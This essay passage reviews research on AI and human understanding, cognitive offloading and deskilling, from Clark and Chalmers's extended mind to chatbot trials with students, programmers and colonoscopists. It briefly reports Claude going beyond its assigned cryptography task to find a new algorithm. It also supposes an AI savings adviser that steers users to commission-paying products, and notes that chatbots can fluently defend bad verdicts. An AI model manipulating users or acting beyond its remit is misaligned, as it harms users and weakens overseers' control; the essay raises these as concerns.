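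Nguyen is right that nobody understands all the mathematics they use. But when Thurston doubted a result as a student, he found he could ask people, and they could explain it or send him to somebody who could. Even when a proof runs to thousands of pages, the people who wrote it understood their own parts. With Valiant's conjecture, there was at first no such person to ask.

### Understanding after the proof

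People may still come to understand a proof that a machine found. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives the best example so far. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers and about *n*³ steps for a network of *n* points. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, and many researchers assumed that no method could lower the exponents. The new algorithms take about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps for 3SUM and *n*<sup>2.9995</sup> for APSP.

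Claude found the key algorithm without being asked to. An Anthropic employee had told it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard, but it found a faster way to solve that problem, in a session with no human input. In September 2026 Anthropic shared the algorithm with Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT, who worked to understand, simplify and strengthen it.

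Their paper explains why the algorithm works. Both problems come down to multiplying two large tables of numbers when only some entries of the resulting table matter. Fast methods calculate every entry together, which wastes effort on the unwanted ones. Calculating the wanted entries one at a time is slow too, because it repeats work that the entries could share. The new algorithm starts from a fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. This method splits the calculation into smaller and smaller pieces, and the algorithm skips any piece that doesn't contribute to a wanted entry. The saving depends on many wanted entries sharing the pieces that remain. Alman and Vassilevska Williams show that they do, because of special features of an algebraic identity in Coppersmith's method. They had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

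The two authors clearly have the abilities on Hills's list. They explain the method in their own words, extend it to new problems, and discuss why it does not work for others, such as finding four numbers that add up to zero. They also generated slightly faster algorithms with Claude, but left these out because they were much more complicated. That choice makes sense if the aim is to help readers understand. The speedup has little practical value for now. For a list of a million numbers, *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> is only about 1 per cent smaller than *n*², and the authors say the hidden constants are enormous.

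This is strong evidence that understanding can follow a machine's proof, but it took two leading specialists who already knew the field. They published in October, so suppose the work took each of them a month. At that rate, the 372 groups of related results in OpenAI's October release would take 62 years of specialist time. Many may not deserve the effort, and Nguyen welcomes the pressure to choose what is worth understanding. AI can also help with the work, as Claude did here by checking details and drafting text. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge expects others to simplify the Riemann proof greatly. The medallists' more serious worry is where the next generation of specialists will come from. Alman and Vassilevska Williams trained by working on problems that machines had not solved, and only experiments on learning can show how well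 other kinds of training would replace this.

### Feeling that one understands

Specialists who write a paper soon discover what they cannot explain. Someone who only reads an AI system's account may not. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that scientists who trust AI to overcome their own limits can come to believe they understand more than they do. They describe three such illusions:

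- An illusion of explanatory depth is a belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. A chemist whose model predicts which compounds are poisonous might think she knows what makes them so.
- An illusion of exploratory breadth is a belief that one is considering every testable hypothesis, when one is considering only those that AI tools can test. Psychologists who replace human volunteers with simulated ones may stop asking questions that need real bodies.
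- An illusion of objectivity is a belief that an AI tool has no standpoint, or represents all of them, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

Messeri and Crockett trace these illusions to the ordinary habit of relying on what other people know. Scientists who treat an AI system as a trusted colleague may mistake its knowledge for their own. Messeri and Crockett conclude that more accurate models will not solve the problem and that more human-like ones could make it worse.

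The mechanism is plausible because people can overestimate their understanding even without AI. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain how they worked. But Messeri and Crockett based their argument on earlier research and scientists' proposals for using AI. They did not measure how often scientists who use AI fall for illusions of understanding, or whether those scientists do so more than colleagues who don't use it. Researchers could test this directly by asking both groups to rate their understanding of a result, then explain it and apply it to a new case without help. If the AI users rated themselves just as highly but did worse, that would support the argument.

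People may still gain understanding from a machine's explanation, and not only the feeling of it. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a language model's output does not qualify as knowledge, partly because the model lacks reflective control over it. Even if that is correct, students learn from textbooks, which have no reflective control either. The abilities Hills lists belong to the learner, and none of them requires the explanation to come from something that understands it.

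How the learner uses the explanation matters more. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd distinguishes deferring to a speaker from a more cooperative kind of testimony, which he argues can give people moral understanding. If Boyd is right, a chatbot could plausibly do something similar for a manager who asked why dismissal would be wrong, objected to the answer and tried out different cases. The manager would still need to judge whether the reasons were good, since a chatbot can defend a bad verdict fluently. A mathematician has an easier task, because she can check each step of a proof.

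Machine explanations can give people real understanding, but feeling that everything is clear is poor evidence of it. The borrower could test her understanding by comparing two new loans without the adviser. If she picked the cheaper one and could say why, that would show she understood the point about interest, even though she had learned it from a machine.

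## Thinking with tools, from writing to chatbots

People have handed mental work to tools for thousands of years, and they achieve far more with the tools than without them. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) opens with an older remark that "there is not much thinking you can do with your bare brain". Nobody tests accountants without paper or astronomers without telescopes, but testing the borrower without her adviser assumes that what matters is what she can do alone.

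The blogger Andy Masley makes a current version of this objection. He says people commit the "lump of cognition fallacy" when they assume there is a fixed amount of thinking to do. If he is right, people who leave some thinking to a machine can think about something else. *Outsourcing thinking* (2026), a blog post that discusses Masley's argument, accepts that people lose certain skills if they don't use them, and says it is more useful to ask which uses of AI are better or worse. The objection can therefore hold even if some skills fade. It mainly challenges the premise that the tool does not make up for the loss.

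### How people decide to use a tool

Psychologists call this habit cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Examples include setting a phone reminder and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture.

The most obvious reason to think with tools is to save effort. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, cite a calculation that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in one's head but about 300 with the rotation button, including the time to select the button. Players often press it just to find out whether a shape would fit.

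People also consider whether they would succeed without the tool, but they can misjudge their own memory. Suppose a shopper would remember nine items out of ten but thinks she would remember seven. If she writes a list, she brings it to the shop four times in five and buys everything. When she leaves it at home, she remembers only three items, because she made no effort to learn them. She averages 8.6 items with the list, which is worse than the nine she would have remembered but better than the seven she expects, so she writes it. Such misjudgements often drive offloading, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). The shopper could also err by trusting the list too much.

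Offloading can become a habit. *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory*, a psychology blog post, describes an experiment in which some people answered hard trivia questions with Google and others from memory. Everyone then got easier questions and could choose whether to search. Of those who had used Google for the hard questions, 30 per cent did not try to answer any of the easier questions from memory.

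Chatbots make offloading more tempting for all these reasons. Asking takes seconds, even when writing the text unaided would take an afternoon. Fluent answers encourage trust, and a user who compares them with her own rough draft may lose confidence in her ability.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the objection its most ambitious form. They asked readers to imagine a brain implant that turns Tetris shapes as fast as the game's button does. If the implant's work counts as thinking, they argued, it is hard to see why the button's should not, since the only difference is that the button is outside the skull. Their general view, known as the extended mind, is that if something outside the head does a job people would call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the thinking.

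In their best-known example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

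They did not think that every shopping list is part of somebody's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because of four features:

- he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant;
- he can get the information easily;
- he automatically endorses what he finds there;
- he consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

They were less sure that the past endorsement is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. They answered the objection that Otto could lose the notebook by pointing out that Inga can lose access to her memory too, when she is asleep or drunk. Their condition is that the information is usually there when needed.

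If a tool can be part of the mind, the erosion argument seems to fail. Someone who gives work to the tool has only moved that work from one part of her mind to another, and testing her without the tool would be like testing her with part of her brain removed. An opinion article in UnHerd complains that the idea of the extended mind has encouraged this complacency, and quotes Chalmers's remark that parts of his iPhone had become parts of him.

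This conclusion does not follow from what Clark and Chalmers argued. Their argument is about where thinking happens, and it leaves open how good the thinking is and how easily someone could lose part of it. They say that removing the outside part would make a person less capable. Chalmers also grants, in a passage quoted in Autonomy's *The ethics of extension*, that people who lost their technological memory might remember less with their brains than they used to.

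In a later version of the example, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, imagine that Inga has a good memory but uses a notebook just as Otto does. They see no reason to deny that the notebook is part of her mind merely because she could manage without it. If they are right, Otto and Inga have equally extended minds, yet only Inga can find the museum after losing her notebook. The erosion argument is about this difference in what people can do without their tools, and the extended mind gives no reason to ignore it.

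### Is a chatbot part of its user's mind?

Some users probably consult a chatbot as regularly as Otto consults his notebook, and they can reach it almost anywhere. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail their conditions, except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. That description fits many more people now that smartphones are common.

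But a company owns the chatbot and can change it. Clark and Chalmers asked but did not settle whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook. Researchers at the University of Waterloo tried something similar in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (2019). They had volunteers type out lists of words to help them remember, then secretly added a word. The volunteers rarely noticed, and they often remembered the extra word as a real one. Users may find it just as hard to tell which of a chatbot's answers have changed after a software update, although an update is not a trick of this kind.

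Such changes are more serious if the chatbot is part of the user's mind. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as wrong as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies this idea to AI and argues that limits on a system that is part of someone's thinking also limit the conditions under which she thinks. On this view, such limits can infringe cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own thought processes. So anyone who uses the idea of the extended mind to dismiss the erosion argument has to accept a different worry, that a company can alter part of its customers' minds.

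Chatbots also usually fail the condition about past endorsement. Otto decided the address was right before he wrote it down, while a chatbot's user typically sees an answer for the first time when she asks. A chatbot that only retrieved her own notes would come closer to meeting the condition.

The most revealing condition is automatic endorsement, which Otto meets because he does not check his notebook. The main fear about chatbots is that people will treat them the same way, a habit that Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. Margondai and colleagues point out that wrong answers from language models often sound confident, so users should not endorse the models' answers automatically. They conclude that a well-used chatbot is "consulted, not extended". This is a serious problem for the objection. A chatbot whose answers a user checks is not part of her mind by the original conditions. If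 she accepts every answer, the chatbot may be part of her mind, but an unreliable part that she never checks.

A defender of the extended mind could relax the condition, since people do not automatically endorse their own memories either. Inga might wonder whether the museum was on 53rd Street or 54th. Clark has since proposed a looser test, which requires the user to know what information is available, roughly how reliable it is, how to combine it with what she already knows and how to get it when she needs it. This seems a better account of how people use both memory and tools. But she must then judge how far to trust the tool, which is one of the abilities people may lose, according to the erosion argument.

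In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold keep the idea that AI can extend a person's mind but stress that it raises new problems. As Margondai and colleagues describe the account, it recognizes that the extended ability can waste away, that users can become dependent, and that someone can manipulate them through the tool, and it does not require automatic endorsement of such tools.

Unlike a notebook, a chatbot can also argue back. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) notes that people probably address chatbots as if they were somebody else. That need not rule chatbots out as parts of a user's mind, because Clark and Chalmers thought another person could be part of one's mind. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names. His wife Nell attended 36 college championship finals in a row with him and remembered the names for him. But if she had told him he was wrong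 about a player, she would have been acting as a second judge, not as his memory, and her objection would have been useful because she did not share his view. A chatbot's objections are useful for the same reason, which counts against treating it as part of the user's mind.

### Clark's advice, and AI as part of the self

Clark regards extending the mind as neither good nor bad in itself, and he takes concerns about chatbots seriously. He set out his views on generative AI in *Nature Communications* in 2025 and discussed them that November with Frankel (2025) in the *New Scientist* article *AI may blunt our thinking skills*. He worries that people who extend their minds into online services will be vulnerable if a power cut or cyberattack takes those services offline, and he thinks offloading can lead to more offloading.

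Clark recommends treating a chatbot as "a colleague that sometimes has great ideas, but sometimes is entirely off the rails". He also says that people write more interesting, more original and better organised essays if they think about the subject before turning to AI. He thinks it is safe to be a little lazy when gathering a lot of public information, as long as one still checks the results. In his article, he calls such good habits "extended cognitive hygiene", a phrase Adhikari (2026) takes up in *Doom Researching*.

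This advice is sensible, but it shows how much the benefits of a chatbot depend on its user. She has to be able to tell a great idea from a badly mistaken one, and she needs some thoughts of her own before she asks. A student who has always started with the chatbot may lack both the judgment and the thoughts.

Gutoreva and colleagues go further than Clark and propose treating AI as part of the user's self. They describe a person and an AI system as one unit whose parts constrain each other. The person sets goals and makes value judgements, while the system finds patterns and combines information. They accept that earlier tools often reorganised mental work without causing a decline, but they think generative AI differs because it produces explanations, weighs evidence and recommends actions. They see the main danger as "unstructured delegation", in which people hand over such work without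 rules for justifying answers, signalling uncertainty or comparing sources.

Those rules are good, but one would set the same rules for an outside adviser. Calling the system part of the self adds little and could discourage people from checking it. Gutoreva and colleagues also want this kind of mutual regulation to replace outside control as the main route to AI safety. Yet a savings adviser that steers its user towards products that pay commissions would cost her just as much if she regarded it as part of herself, and outside testers might still be the first to notice. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested their framework directly and that claims based mainly on chatbots may not apply to agents.

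### What happened with earlier tools

The general objection also rests on history, so it matters how good the historical evidence is.

#### Writing

In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on it instead of exercising their memories. They will read a great deal without being taught and will seem wise when they are not. Socrates adds that a written text cannot answer a reader's questions and can only repeat the same words.

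Thamus may have been right that readers memorise less than people who have no books, although people often cite his fear as one that proved foolish. Few would give up literacy to recover that skill. Frankel also mentions evidence that writing things down helps people remember them. Nobody measured what happened when writing spread, and schools, cities and trade changed people's thinking too. The history of literacy is good evidence that a society can give up some memory and gain greatly, but weak evidence about any particular skill.

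#### Calculators

Researchers have studied calculators much more carefully. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, one by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart that combined 79 studies in 1986 and one by Aimee Ellington that combined 54 in 2003. Both found that calculators generally improved pupils' calculation and problem solving.

This success had limits. Hembree and Dessart found that average pupils in the fourth grade, aged about nine or ten, seemed to learn basic skills less well with sustained calculator use. Ellington found the clearest gains when pupils could also use calculators in the tests. When they couldn't, results were mixed, although their skills did not suffer. Teachers in these studies also taught mathematics alongside calculator use. The evidence strongly suggests that a tool can take over part of a skill without harm if people still learn the rest, but it does not show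 what would happen without the lessons.

#### Search engines

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up later, though they may remember where to find it. This became known as the Google effect. Parts of the study have failed to replicate, including the finding that hard questions make people think of computers, which the Social Sciences Replication Project retested in 2018.

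That failure doesn't settle the claim about memory, which came from a different experiment in the same paper. In 2021 Jordan Schooler and Benjamin Storm found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information, but only if they had reason to think the computer would save it reliably. This fits the idea that people offload more when they trust the tool.

Reviewers disagree about how much weight the original study deserves. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, call the Google effect well documented, while Margondai and colleagues cite the study only as history. That caution seems justified, because Žnidarič and colleagues set out to collect negative findings and did not assess the quality of individual studies. Even so, they report that fears of widespread "digital dementia" are greatly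 overstated. Only 21 of the 584 empirical papers they found were about AI.

#### Satellite navigation

Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) studied 50 regular drivers. Those who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way in a virtual environment. When the researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, those who had used it more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. The heavier users did not report a worse sense of direction to begin with, which makes it less likely that they used satellite navigation because they were already bad at navigating.

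This is the most direct evidence from an older tool that an unused ability weakens. But the sample was only 13 people, and the researchers did not decide who used satellite navigation, so something else could explain the decline. The evidence also concerns a skill that many drivers would happily give up.

A much larger body of evidence points the other way. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which Jared Benge and Michael Scullin found that people who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This may be partly because people stop using technology when their minds begin to fail. The result counts against the idea that technology in general ruins people's minds, though it could hide losses in individual skills such as navigation.

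### Which tool is a chatbot most like?

A chatbot can do the work of any of these tools, so the answer depends on what someone asks it to do. The table compares the earlier tools with a chatbot that writes a whole essay.

| Tool | What it does | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Keeps words | Thinks of them |
| Calculator | Works out a sum | Decides which sum to do |
| Search engine | Finds pages | Compares them and draws a conclusion |
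| Satellite navigation | Plans the route and gives each turn | Chooses the destination and drives |
| Chatbot writing an essay | Finds material, weighs it and words the argument | Sets the question and accepts or rejects the result |

Search engines seem the closest earlier tool to chatbots because people ask both similar questions, but someone who searches the web usually has to choose between pages and combine the information. Frankel describes an experiment by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun in which 1,100 people researched how to plant a vegetable garden and then wrote advice about it. Those who used ChatGPT tended to write shorter essays with fewer references to facts than those who used a web search. Adhikari argues that researchers normally come to understand a subject by summarising, comparing and planning, so a person who leaves these tasks to a chatbot may retain little of the many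 explanations they collect.

For someone who wants a finished answer, a chatbot is more like satellite navigation than like writing or a calculator. Satellite navigation plans the whole route, and the driver can arrive without having thought about how the streets connect. Writing and calculators have a better record, but they leave their users much more of the thinking, so that record is a poor reason to expect chatbots to be harmless when they do most of the work. Margondai and colleagues make a similar argument, although they stress that it is still a hypothesis with early and limited support.

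Chatbots differ from satellite navigation in two ways that make them more worrying. Navigation is one skill, while people can ask a chatbot to do almost any kind of reasoning. A driver also soon finds out if the system has taken her to the wrong place, but someone who accepts a chatbot's bad argument about a tax or a war may never discover the mistake.

Chatbots also have an advantage over ordinary navigation systems. A driver cannot ask a navigation system why it chose a route, or have it criticise a route she has planned herself. A student can write her own essay and ask a chatbot for the strongest objection to it. The chatbot can answer her questions, which Socrates said a written text could not do, and she still has to think of a reply to the objection.

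## Whether skills fade when machines do the work

In many chatbot experiments, unlike the study of drivers and satellite navigation, researchers decide at random who uses the chatbot. They then take it away and measure unaided performance, or how well people do the task without it. In several of these experiments, the people who had used the chatbot did worse, which can happen for three different reasons.

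### Never learned, lost, or not tried

A person who seems to have lost a skill may never have acquired it. People learn a procedure largely by trying to recall it, getting it wrong and finding out why. This slows practice down, but when practice goes smoothly, people can retain little of it. A chatbot that supplies answers improves their results during practice but removes much of the recall and correction that would have taught them.

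A person may also lose a skill she once had, which researchers call deskilling. Winfred Arthur and colleagues reviewed the research in 1998 and found that people lost more of a skill the longer they went without practising it, and that they kept physical skills better than mental ones. A translator who has spent ten years correcting machine drafts might type as fast as ever but be slower to find the right phrase.

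A person may also keep a skill but become less willing to use it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest two ways this could happen. If a chatbot routinely finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to expect that speed, so each use could make working without it feel harder and less appealing. People who seldom work unaided also don't find out what they are capable of, so they may give up on problems they could have solved.

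Each cause needs its own test. To detect a skill that people failed to acquire, researchers can compare learners who had AI with learners who did not. To detect a lost skill, they have to test skilled people before and after they start using the machine. To detect a loss of willingness, they have to count how often people try, separately from how often they succeed.

### Fractions and reading

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, 354 people worked through fraction problems that increased from one step, such as 5/6 − 1/3, to three. About half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had every problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on the same three problems without help. They could skip any problem, and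 their pay did not depend on their answers.

The table gives the results on the final three problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved without AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

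The 17-point gap in the first experiment is unreliable. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do basic fractions. But people with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If the excluded people had stayed in and solved none of the final problems, the averages would have been about 54 per cent without AI and 55 per cent with it. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that uneven exclusions could in principle explain the whole gap.

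Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment to avoid this problem. They gave 667 people three easy problems before anyone had the AI, and used the results to decide whom to exclude. The two groups then lost similar shares, about 12 and 13 per cent. The control group also had a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, so that both groups had something taken away before the test. The gap shrank to six percentage points. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large (p = 0.019), but the overall difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The six-point gap is the best estimate of the effect on fractions, and amounts to about one more failure in every 17 problems.

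The third experiment tested reading comprehension. For each question, the 201 participants read two short texts that disagreed and said how one author would respond to the other. One group answered five questions with GPT-5 and then the last three alone. They got 76 per cent of those three right, against 89 per cent in the control group. They also skipped more questions. Any answer given within five seconds, which is too little time to read the texts, counted as a skip. Few people can get much better at reading in ten minutes, so missed practice explains this result less convincingly than it explains the fractions result, and reduced effort explains it more convincingly.

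Skipped problems counted as wrong, so skipping could account for up to about half the gap in each experiment. The rest came from people who tried and failed. The AI group probably missed practice that the others got, and some of them also stopped trying. It is unlikely that anyone forgot how to do fractions in ten minutes. Nothing was at stake in the experiments, and the people who gave up might persist with a task that had consequences, such as a tax return.

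#### Answers or hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the AI. The 61 per cent who said they mainly wanted answers had solved 65 per cent of the test problems and skipped 13 per cent. The 27 per cent who said they wanted hints or clarifications had solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, close to the control group's results.

Participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the results do not establish that asking for hints protects people. Those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn or better at fractions to begin with. The groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, but three easy problems are a crude measure of skill. Comparisons between such groups can be misleading. The remaining 12 per cent, who reported not using the AI at all, solved 89 per cent of the test problems, 12 points more than the control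 group. Neither group had help from AI, so the people who chose not to use it were probably more able or more motivated than average.

### Pupils and programmers

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) by assigning different kinds of chatbot at random. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised it and then sat an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbooks. Others had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. A third group had a guarded tutor, which used the same model but was given the correct solutions, notes on common mistakes and instructions to offer hints instead of answers.

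During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the guarded tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the group without AI, and the guarded-tutor group did about as well as the group without AI. Pupils who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less.

This trial is strong evidence that a chatbot can stop people acquiring a skill. It also shows that practice scores are a poor measure of learning, since the guarded tutor more than doubled them without improving exam results. The trial cannot show which safeguard prevented the harm, because the guarded tutor had both the right solutions and instructions not to reveal them. The plain chatbot solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time, so some pupils were copying mistakes. Today's models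 would rarely get school mathematics wrong, which removes one source of harm but makes copying more tempting.

Adults learning at work face a similar problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 experienced programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks as fast as they could. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. The others could use documentation and web search, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

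The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (reported in the paper as 17 per cent). On average they were not significantly faster. All of them finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time, but those without AI still learned more. The widest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check code that an AI has written. Shen and Tamkin attribute this gap to the people without AI having met more errors and fixed them alone.

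The researchers also watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
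| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The control group averaged about 65 per cent, so the people who asked only about concepts did as well as those without AI. The slowest group scored worst, which suggests that people learn little from spending a long time on a task if the machine does the reasoning. But these groups are tiny (the 86 per cent comes from two people), and the participants chose how to use the assistant, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

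Most of these tests came within minutes of the practice, but a gap in learning can last for weeks. André Barcaui (2025) gave undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic with or without ChatGPT. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5 per cent of the questions right, compared with 68.5 per cent for the others.

People who finish more work with AI do not necessarily learn to do that work themselves. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training who used AI to do data science. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton because the consultants lost their new abilities without it.

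### Tutors that improve learning

Other trials have found that people learn more with AI. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class in a physics course at Harvard. Half of the 194 students studied one topic at home with the tutor and another in class, and the other half did the reverse. In class, students worked through problems together with help from instructors. The tutor led them one step at a time through solutions written in advance. On tests taken straight afterwards, students had gained more than twice as much from the tutor as from the class, typically in less time.

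This is a demanding comparison, because students usually learn more in classes of this kind than in lectures. But students could take the tutor's lesson at their own pace, which may explain part of the gain. The trial also covered only two lessons at a highly selective university.

In 2025, a World Bank team led by Martín De Simone reported on a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria, in which secondary pupils used a chatbot to study English while teachers guided them. Their test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with pupils outside the programme, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The programme also gave pupils extra lessons, so the trial does not show how much the chatbot contributed.

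These results are compatible with the harm in Turkey, because a tutor that asks for the next step leaves the pupil to work it out, while a plain chatbot will do it for her. *AI Cosmos* (2026) gives some further evidence that design matters. Learners using its purpose-built system gained 0.56 standard deviations more than learners with an ordinary assistant. The advantage over a chatbot set up to act as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance. Neither comparison shows whether the learners would have done better without any AI.

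Ruiqi Deng and colleagues (2025) pooled 69 experiments with ChatGPT in education and found that it improved academic performance on average, but they urged caution, partly because of how the experiments had tested students afterwards. This is a serious weakness, and it leaves the effect on skill unsettled. If students can use ChatGPT in the final test, or hand in coursework written with it, they may score higher only because ChatGPT is good at the task.

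### Pilots and doctors

Trials with learners cannot show whether experts lose skills they already have, but aviation provides some evidence because airlines automated much of flying decades before chatbots existed. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, though they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that computers usually handled, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising when an instrument had failed. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots might keep these skills better if they actively followed what the automation was doing.

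Nobody had tested these pilots before they came to rely on automation, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost. But its results fit the finding that mental skills fade sooner than physical ones. This is relevant to chatbots because they take over mental work.

#### Colonoscopy in Poland

The most discussed evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months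 before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before they had used AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, did not change.

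Workload is the most obvious alternative explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues had listed the workload among their study's limitations, explaining that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

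Two other results are also reasons for caution. Detection fell most at the centre that started with the highest rate, dropping about 12 points from 39.7 per cent. An unusually good three months is often followed by a more ordinary three, so that centre's rate might have fallen anyway. And even on days with AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before they had ever used it. Budzyń and colleagues think the AI may have partly made up for a loss of skill. If so, other trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI, because they compare it with doctors whom AI has already made less careful. But a heavier workload could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

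Even if the fall was real, the doctors may still have been able to recognise an adenoma. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to others. In their view, this is dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. A doctor who kept this habit when working without AI would miss growths she could easily have recognised. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as a source of hypotheses and call for better trials.

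#### The Norwegian results

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth at least five millimetres across.

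| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the AI was gone, neither group performed significantly differently from how it had at the start. The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI, but the researchers could not show that these doctors had learned anything lasting from it.

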